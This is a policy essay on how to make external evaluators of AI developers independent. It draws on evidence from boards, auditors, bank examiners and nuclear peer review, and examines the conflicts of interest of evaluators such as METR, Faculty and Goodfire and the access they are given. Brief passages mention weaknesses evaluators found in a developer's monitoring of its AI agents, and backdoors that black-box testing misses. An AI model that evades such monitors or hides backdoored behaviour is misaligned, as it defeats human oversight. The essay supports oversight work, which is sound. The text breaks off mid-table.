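Research mostly finds that independent directors don't raise profits on average. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, followed 934 large American companies over about a decade. Companies with low profits tended to appoint more independent directors, but this didn't improve their results. Dalton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1998 by combining 54 earlier studies. In Denmark, Hansmann and Thomsen also found no significant link between profits and the share of managers on the company's board.

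An average effect near zero can hide gains at some companies and losses at others. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) studied American companies that had to add outside directors under new rules in the early 2000s. Because the rules forced the change, the results are less likely to reflect companies' own choices. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where information was hard to obtain. AI developers surely belong in the second group, unless they give directors staff and direct access to evidence.

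Evidence on misconduct is more favourable to outside directors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar ones that had not. The honest companies had a larger share of outside directors, but having an audit committee made no significant difference. The study can't show that outsiders prevented fraud, since honest managers may be more willing to appoint them.

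Who picked the directors also matters. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) found that the more directors had joined after the chief executive took office, the less likely the board was to dismiss the chief executive for poor results, even when those directors were formally independent. This supports letting a trust or another outside group appoint directors.

The null results on profit are only a weak argument against outside directors for AI developers, because nobody proposes such directors in order to raise profits. If they improved safety without reducing profit, that would be a success. But the studies give no reason to expect that independence alone will be enough.

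### Audit committees and the auditors' regulator

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its audit committee consisted of outside directors, and an accounting professor chaired it. But one member earned consulting fees from the company, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, made more from advising Enron than from auditing it.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Every member of a listed company's audit committee must now be an independent director who takes no consulting fees from the company. The committee, not management, hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The committee must have a way to receive confidential complaints from staff, and the company must pay for any advisers the committee needs. A designer could copy all of these rules into the charter of an AI safety committee.

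The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, including the largest ones every year, and can fine or ban them. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects. Companies still pay their own auditors, and later experiments have raised doubts about that arrangement.

The case for independent audit committees is weaker than their popularity suggests. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) reviewed the research and found little support for the idea that a fully independent committee prevents more wrongdoing than a mostly independent one. There is better evidence for inspecting auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared foreign auditors who faced possible American inspection with those in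 countries that refused to let the inspectors in. Auditors who faced possible inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls, a difference that did not exist before inspections began.

In 2018 prosecutors charged former staff of the regulator with leaking its confidential inspection plans to one of the largest audit firms, where some of them had taken or wanted jobs. Staff at a supervisor of AI evaluators would face the same temptation, because few employers need their specialised skills.

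Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to apply, while AI evaluators still disagree about what a good test looks like. This makes a regulator's job harder, but the regulator could still check from the start whether evaluators disclosed their conflicts of interest, kept proper records and reported what the developer had prevented them from seeing.

### Examiners inside large banks

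Federal agencies station examiners in the largest American banks year-round. These examiners are the nearest equivalent to embedded evaluators at an AI developer, but they have much more power. They have a legal right to see the bank's records, they grade the bank, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

More supervision seems to reduce risk at banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares equally large banks in different Federal Reserve districts, some of which receive more scrutiny because the Fed gives extra attention to the largest banks in each district. The banks with more scrutiny had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

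Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank examiners often found problems but did not insist that banks fix them. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual in the five years before its collapse, the largest bank failure in American history. The agency that supervised the bank received more than a tenth of its income from fees the bank paid. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, at the New York Fed's request. He found that supervisors there deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to disagree with their superiors.

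When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they did find. Signature Bank failed two days later. Its federal supervisor had struggled for years to fill posts on the teams that examined large banks in New York.

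Access alone is not enough to get problems fixed. If examiners with legal powers can let dozens of findings stay open, evaluators who depend on an invitation will find it even harder to insist on repairs. Unresolved findings should therefore go to the board of directors automatically, for example after 60 days, so that no evaluator has to decide whether to offend the developer. Rotating evaluators between developers would also make them less likely to become too friendly with one, though they would know less about its systems.

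### The nuclear industry's peer review

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Every operator belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting.

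Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competitors agreed to this because they believed another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. By law, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the operators of all other reactors must also contribute. The maximum is currently more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner more even if it never has an accident.

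INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can put pressure on the people who run it. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant had not improved enough. After the shutdown, INPO sent a scathing assessment to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

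Emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because every plant joined, leaving no comparison group, and the federal regulator also became stricter after 1979. Peer review has also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had caught.

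AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one disaster would bring restrictions on all of them. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that lost nothing by teaching one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and inspectors on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill faced the same problem in 2011 when it recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. Such an institute could use its own staff as inspectors instead.

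The shared liability would be harder to copy. No law makes Anthropic pay if an OpenAI model causes a disaster, or the reverse. Developers could create something similar by contract. If six of them each promised $2 billion towards the damage from a catastrophe at any of them, each would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety tests. They might also have a reason to keep one another's failures quiet, so a public regulator would need access to the reports, as it has in the nuclear industry.

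The table compares the forms by what gives each its power and what it needs in order to work at an AI developer.

| Form | Source of power | Evidence | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foundation | A permanent majority of votes | Higher profits where boards are mostly separate, though cause is uncertain | Few shared directors and an active state supervisor |
| French mission committee and verifier | Access to documents, a published opinion and loss of the label | Descriptive studies only | Specific goals that the company can't easily weaken |
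| German employee seats | A legal right to a third or half of the supervisory board | Little or no effect on wages and no harm to investment; safety not studied | Protection from dismissal and limits on voting where shares create a conflict |
| Comply-or-explain code | Publicity and investors' votes | Fast changes to boards; in Britain, more dismissals after poor results | Readers who care about safety and can act on a bad explanation |
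| Independent directors | Votes on the board | No average effect on profits; some link with less fraud | Easy access to information, and appointment by someone other than the chief executive |
| Audit committee and auditors' regulator | Statute, control over hiring the auditor, and inspections | Weak for fully independent committees, stronger for inspections | Agreed standards and funding that inspected firms don't control |
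| Resident bank examiners | Legal access, grades and orders | Less risk under closer supervision, but serious failures before 2008 and in 2023 | Deadlines that force unresolved findings upwards |
| Nuclear peer review | Shared liability, insurance premiums and pressure from peers | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, with no comparison group | Each company pays when another has an accident |

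## Choosing and paying overseers who have no financial stake

Unlike bank examiners, outside evaluators of AI developers usually need permission from the company they examine to come back the next year. Reuters reports that experts doubt the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anyone setting up an oversight body needs a way to decide whether a candidate is independent enough, and a way to pay overseers that doesn't give them a reason to be lenient.

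### A test of independence

Each candidate should list every tie to the developer, its competitors and its main investors. The list should cover the past four years, anything now under discussion, and the ties of close relatives and anyone who shares the candidate's home. An organisation should do the same for itself, its leaders and its largest donors.

The people making the appointment can then ask two questions about each tie. Would the candidate gain or lose anything if the findings were harsh? If the full details became public, would a reasonable outsider trust the findings materially less? *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which uses a version of the second question. If the answer to either question is yes, disclosing the tie isn't enough, because disclosure warns readers but leaves the incentive in place.

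| Tie | Usual remedy | Detail to settle in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options in the developer or a competitor | Bar | Candidates sell before they start; giving the shares to a relative doesn't count |
| Fees for the review | Fixed pay | The amount is set in advance and never depends on the findings |
| Other business with the developer | Bar above a small amount | The limit covers the whole corporate group, not just the review team |
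| Donations from the developer or its staff | Bar | Free use of models counts as a donation, so its value should at least be public |
| Shared funders | Disclosure, and a cap on any one donor's share of the budget | Large donors disclose their investments in AI companies |
| Past job or consulting work | Cooling-off period, or recusal from reviews of that company | Two to four years |
| Hoped-for job | Immediate recusal, and a ban on joining the developer for two years afterwards | The duty starts with the first conversation, not with an offer |
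| Friendship, romance or a shared home | Recusal for close ties, disclosure for looser ones | The overseer reports the tie, and someone else decides how close it is |
| Wish for another term | Single long term | The developer has no say in any extension |

Rules in other fields can suggest how large a payment should count as a conflict of interest and how far back to check. UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists*, which covers people who judge applications for British public research money, treats a reviewer as conflicted if the applicant's organisation pays them more than £5,000 a year. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, as Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

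That second article criticises AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups. Its checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under review or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, sets up an evaluation group with money from the company's investor, and accepts a job offer from the company during the review. The checklist has no specific question about any of this.

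### How existing rules compare

Stock exchange rules require independent directors to be independent of management, but allow them a financial stake in the company. On the Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, a director can't count as independent if the company employed them in the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000, excluding board fees, in any 12 months of that period. But they can own any number of shares, because Nasdaq sees no harm in directors wanting what shareholders want. Its definition is therefore a poor one for choosing overseers who may have to delay a profitable product.

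The American rules for financial auditors are stricter. The people working on an audit, and their immediate families, can't own any shares in the client. An auditor who starts discussing a job with the client must report it and leave the audit. The partner in charge must be replaced after five years. But the client still pays the audit firm and can keep it for decades. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

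In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking that evaluators have full editorial control and funding they can count on even after unflattering findings. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and the heads of several evaluation groups, who know the work well but stand to gain if developers hire more evaluators.

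| Matter | Nasdaq independent director | US financial auditor | Researchers' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Allowed | Banned for the audit team and immediate family | No specific rule for individuals; evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts |
| Past job there | Three-year gap | No auditing of periods in which the person worked there | No specific rule |
| Other business | Payments up to 5% of the recipient's revenue, or $200,000 if that is more | Almost no joint business, and limits on other services | No "significant" business |
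| Pay that depends on findings | No specific rule | Banned | Banned |
| Who chooses the overseer | Shareholders, usually from the board's nominees | The board's audit committee | Not settled |

The letter's conditions are a reasonable minimum for organisations but barely cover individuals. They also allow a developer to choose an evaluator and pay its fee. An oversight body could combine these conditions with the auditors' rules on shares and job negotiations, and also limit how long an evaluator can work with one developer.

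### Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside it. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to make Anthropic's models misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

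Accenture is too large to depend on this contract. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, at $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue. A small evaluator with only one or two clients would find it much harder to risk losing Anthropic. But the contract may matter a great deal to the people who run Faculty.

The two companies' other business is a bigger problem. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture makes money by helping clients use Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this relationship conflicts with the letter's condition on other business.

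Financial regulators have punished a similar conflict of interest in auditing. Ernst & Young audited the software company PeopleSoft while also earning consulting fees for installing PeopleSoft's products. In 2004 an SEC judge barred the firm from taking on new listed audit clients for six months.

Anthropic responds that the work is too urgent to wait for a better source of money. It says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding evaluators. It has also brought in METR, which covers its own costs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can plausibly claim financial independence, but its joint business group with Anthropic makes operational independence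 harder to claim.

So Faculty fails the letter's test, unless "significant" has an unusual meaning. Faculty could still find faults, as a company's own testers do. For the public to rely on its results, Accenture would need to separate the pay and promotion of Faculty's evaluators from sales of Claude, and an independent evaluator would need to recheck some of them.

### METR

METR has far fewer financial ties. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it accepts a significant amount of free model usage from developers, who could withdraw it.

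According to AFP, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' rules, under which living with or dating someone at the client would normally be a conflict of interest.

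Bak-Coleman describes a wider network in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator with similar connections to assess oil companies. Such connections could bias an evaluator, though not necessarily in a developer's favour, since many of these donors worry about AI and may welcome alarming findings. Capping each donor's share of an evaluator's budget would help limit bias in either direction.

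METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, tries to mitigate conflicts of interest, and discloses in its reports any that remain. In 2026 its staff also publicly reported new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. This is only modest evidence of independence, because developers often welcome news of a fault they can fix. Publishing a finding that a developer should not release its main product would be a harder test of METR's independence.

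Critics have a stronger case about evaluators' job ties to the developers they assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also found that a former OpenAI employee who had joined METR contributed to a report covering OpenAI, and that the report's checklist omitted his recent job.

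METR does better than Accenture on the financial part of the test, but it needs stricter rules on jobs and social ties. Several would be fairly easy to adopt. METR could bar people from reviewing a developer they recently worked for or are discussing a job with, rent its own offices, and publish the value of the free model usage it receives. Banning all friendships across the industry would be impractical in such a small field.

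### Goodfire's work for OpenAI

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is one of the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, a direct competitor of OpenAI owns part of one of its evaluators. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake but could still do the evaluation. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their medical guideline panels. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

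Goodfire may also have a reason to please OpenAI. thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners aren't simply after OpenAI's money, but they may hope for a better offer. Goodfire also uses its own commercial platform for the assessment, so the work could help sell that platform. Anthropic's stake could make Goodfire look too harsh on OpenAI, and a possible sale to OpenAI could make it look too lenient. These conflicts don't cancel out, because they give readers a reason to doubt a finding in either direction.

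Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. thezvi therefore thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. In Goodfire's defence, it also plans to publish what it learns as the work progresses, and few organisations can do this kind of analysis. Still, "specialist supplier" describes Goodfire more accurately than "independent overseer". To act as an overseer, it should publish its shareholders' stakes and rule out a sale to OpenAI during the assessment and for two years afterwards.

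### Why payment by the inspected company biases reports

If a company can replace a strict inspector, inspectors who want more work learn to be lenient, so the company can get a favourable report without bribing anyone. Inspectors also compete on price, and one that skips expensive tests can charge less.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the rest, chosen at random, got a new one:

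- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, about $900. Factories under the old system paid 24,000 on average, less than it cost to do the measurements properly.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
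- In the second year auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per factory, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The old system produced unreliable reports. For soot and other fine particles, auditors reported only 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of factories just under the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious, when only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

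The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly about factories that neither chose nor paid them. This suggests that the auditors' incentives, rather than their character, explain the improvement. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

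The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks alone might achieve little if a factory could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. Gujarat's existing safeguards, such as certifying auditors every two years and limiting them to three years in a row at one factory, had not stopped the false reports. Enforcement probably mattered too. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment, so owners had reason to fear an honest report. 3ie, which helped fund the research, credits it with improving Gujarat's audit system.

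AI evaluators aren't known to invent results as some of Gujarat's auditors did. But they lack agreed standards, which leaves more room for unconscious bias towards a client. A bonus for matching a second team's conclusions would be a mistake, since it would reward evaluators for guessing the usual answer. An oversight body could still copy the other three changes by assigning the evaluator, paying a flat fee that covers thorough work, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without telling the first team which ones.

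### Independence and expertise

The people who best understand advanced AI mostly work for developers, used to work for them, or could easily get a job at one. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR has to hire people who might otherwise join a leading developer, so it competes with those companies on pay. An oversight body that excluded everyone with a connection to the industry might have members who can't tell when an executive's explanation is wrong.

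An oversight body can ban its overseers from holding any financial stake in a developer while being more flexible about their past jobs. Someone who has worked at a developer has learned how models are built. Owning shares in one gives an overseer a motive to favor the developer but no useful knowledge, and they can sell the shares or decline the appointment.

Paul Christiano, for example, was appointed to the OpenAI Foundation's board. He left OpenAI in 2021, so a four-year cooling-off period would not exclude him, but he would have to disclose his more recent role at Anthropic's trust. That seems right, since few people know as much about the risks, and anyone reading his votes can take his connection to a competitor into account.

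The medical panels' rule offers another way to use experts with conflicts of interest. A body could have nine voting members with no financial ties to any developer and no recent job at one, and appoint four technical advisers who left developers in the past two years. The advisers would explain the evidence, question the company's engineers, and leave before the vote. At least three of the nine members should have enough technical knowledge to challenge the advisers, or the vote won't really be independent. Pay also has to be high enough to attract such people. A specialist who gives up a developer's salary to work full-time for the body will expect far more than the modest fees that Danish foundation directors earn.

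### Who appoints and removes overseers

A developer that chooses its own overseers can pick people who are likely to agree with it without breaking any rule on conflicts of interest. A nominating panel could instead choose the first members of a standing body. A national academy of sciences, a university that takes no money from AI companies and a consumer organisation could each name one person to the panel. The developer could suggest candidates, and object to one on stated grounds such as a security risk, but the panel would decide.

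The same panel could choose later members, or the body could choose them itself. Letting the body choose protects it well from the developer, but its members may keep appointing people like themselves. A sensible compromise is for the body to propose two candidates for each seat and the panel to choose one.

A single long term would suit these members, as it would trustees. If nine members served six years each, three seats would come up every two years, so neither a new chief executive nor a new panel could replace most of the body quickly. The first members would need terms of two, four and six years to start the rotation.

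The developer shouldn't be able to remove a member. The rules should list the grounds for removal, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest, a serious leak or repeated absence, and exclude anything to do with a member's findings or votes. Removing a member could take the votes of six of the other eight, and that member could appeal to a retired judge. Since members may protect a friend, the nominating panel should also be able to ask the judge to remove a member on the same grounds.

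To choose evaluators, the body could keep a list of qualified organisations and draw one at random for each assessment, leaving out any that have a conflict of interest with the developer. If a specialised subject such as biological weapons has only one or two qualified organisations, the body would have to choose directly and publish its reasons.

Developers will probably keep choosing their own evaluators for some time, but they could promise to follow the rule for dismissing a financial auditor whenever they end an evaluator's work early. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the auditor writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Similar disclosures would make it harder for a developer to drop a strict evaluator quietly.

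### Where the money should come from

Fees from the companies being evaluated are the easiest funding to arrange. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes the case for them. Apollo, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, generally asks for a fair market price and argues that evaluators should follow the example of larger, established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These are good rules, and fees let evaluators grow along with demand. But the rules don't remove the incentive to please a company in order to be hired again, which is how auditing, an established industry, went wrong in Gujarat.

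Philanthropy frees an evaluator from relying on its clients' money but makes it rely on donors, who may lose interest or own shares in AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR nevertheless raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, though smaller or less well-connected groups may struggle to match that.

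An endowment would give overseers the most freedom, because no one could threaten to stop paying them, but a body that spends $68 million a year and draws 4% of its assets would need $1.7 billion at the start. The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board provides less freedom, since it has depended on further payments from Meta. An endowment shouldn't hold AI companies' shares, or the overseers' budget would rise and fall with the value of the companies they oversee.

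Public money makes overseers independent of both developers and donors, and it gives them a better claim to act for the public. But a government may cut the budget after an election, or be lenient with a company it sees as a national asset. Government pay scales also make it hard to compete with developers for staff. Public money would be more dependable if a legislature approved it for several years at a time.

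Pooled funding seems the best main source for now. Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), similarly thinks that companies can pay for their audits but should not choose the auditor. MINT Research reports that AVERI refuses cash from leading developers and their executives but accepts free use of their models. AVERI took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind.

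A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise a lot. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so it would owe $17 million for that quarter, or $68 million over a year at the same revenue. That is close to the $71 million in METR's commitments, although METR may spend those over more than one year. It is only about a third of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its work with Accenture. If several developers paid at the same rate, the fund could support a number of evaluators and still pay for re-checks.

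A levy on current revenue would give the fund a slight interest in the developer's success. If a harsh report delayed a model and cost the developer $1 billion in sales, the fund would lose $1 million. Basing each payment on revenue from two years earlier would keep a report from affecting the fund's income until long after publication. A new developer would have to pay a minimum amount, since it would have no earlier revenue. Either way, the fund should pay evaluators a flat fee.

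The fund must also be able to keep operating if its largest contributor stops paying after a dispute. Developers could pay a year in advance and give two years' notice before leaving, and the fund could keep a year's spending in reserve. Contributors should have no seats on the fund's board and no say in which evaluator reviews them, because otherwise they would still control the money pooled through the levy.

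## What overseers may see and publish

An evaluator with secure, independent funding still depends on the developer for evidence. The developer decides which models, records and staff the evaluator can access, and their contract determines how much of what the evaluator finds becomes public.

METR later explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, should not be considered audits. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and the companies had not formally agreed to consider the results before releasing the models. OpenAI did not let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of their choice). They also did not see the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. A reassuring result would therefore have been weak evidence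 about the version OpenAI released.

### From the public model to the staff

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time to test it. The paper is about what a model can do. An overseer who wants to know how the company behaves also needs access to its internal documents and staff, so the table adds both.

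| What the overseer can reach | What it can discover | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Harmful behaviour that any user could trigger | Abilities hidden by safety filters, and any danger before release |
| Unreleased model | Dangerous abilities while there is still time to delay the release | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and which dangerous subjects the data covered | What managers knew and decided |
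| Internal documents | The company's own test results, incident reports and reasons for decisions | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Disputes, near misses and good places to look | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

Even testing a public model can be risky. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish evaluators for testing.

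Testers can have three levels of access to an unreleased model. With black-box access, they question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model and see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets them see and change all its internal calculations.

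Deeper access helps most with rare or hidden behaviour. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. Charnock and colleagues also point out that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour.

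They propose three standard packages:

- **AL1** gives black-box access to several versions of the model, including one without safety training, along with basic information about its training and safeguards. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the company's own tests. It suits a model that is much more capable than the last one.
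- **AL3** adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports. It suits cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, analysing the insides of models, seems a step in that direction.

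AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. The figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice evaluators have often had much less. Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither extra time nor deeper access can fully replace the other, because some backdoors will escape a black-box tester who has months, and nobody can digest a full set of training records in a week. A drawback of long tests is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

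### "Sufficient" access and "minimum" information

Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends giving them the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the company's own test results and a list of known weaknesses. Tying access to the question under study makes sense, but people can easily disagree about what is "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues observe that the standard doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

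SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI could help someone make biological weapons, helped write AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters, chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. It reports which versions it tested and whether its access was good enough. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions secret so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the others.

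The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also wants assessors to prove that they can keep secrets before they receive any.

The minimum necessary access and sufficient access could turn out to be the same, so the disagreement is about who decides. A developer that wants its evaluators to be credible could let the oversight body or a neutral expert settle disputed requests. If it won't, the evaluator should at least be free to publish a list of what it asked for and did not get. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules go further and would give the European Commission's own evaluators every level of access that a developer's employees have.

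### The September pledges and what followed

In 2026 OpenAI tried out a restricted form of embedded evaluation. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Company staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

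In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies. In response, Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

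Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Evaluators in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's. METR, which has six staff at Anthropic, is the only evaluator in the top tier.

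On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. OpenAI links the programme to its promises under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's. It draws on Reuters, thezvi, Boise State Public Radio and two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

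| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months, with a team of six | Transluce has six weeks, and about eight more planned for early 2027; no length reported for the others |
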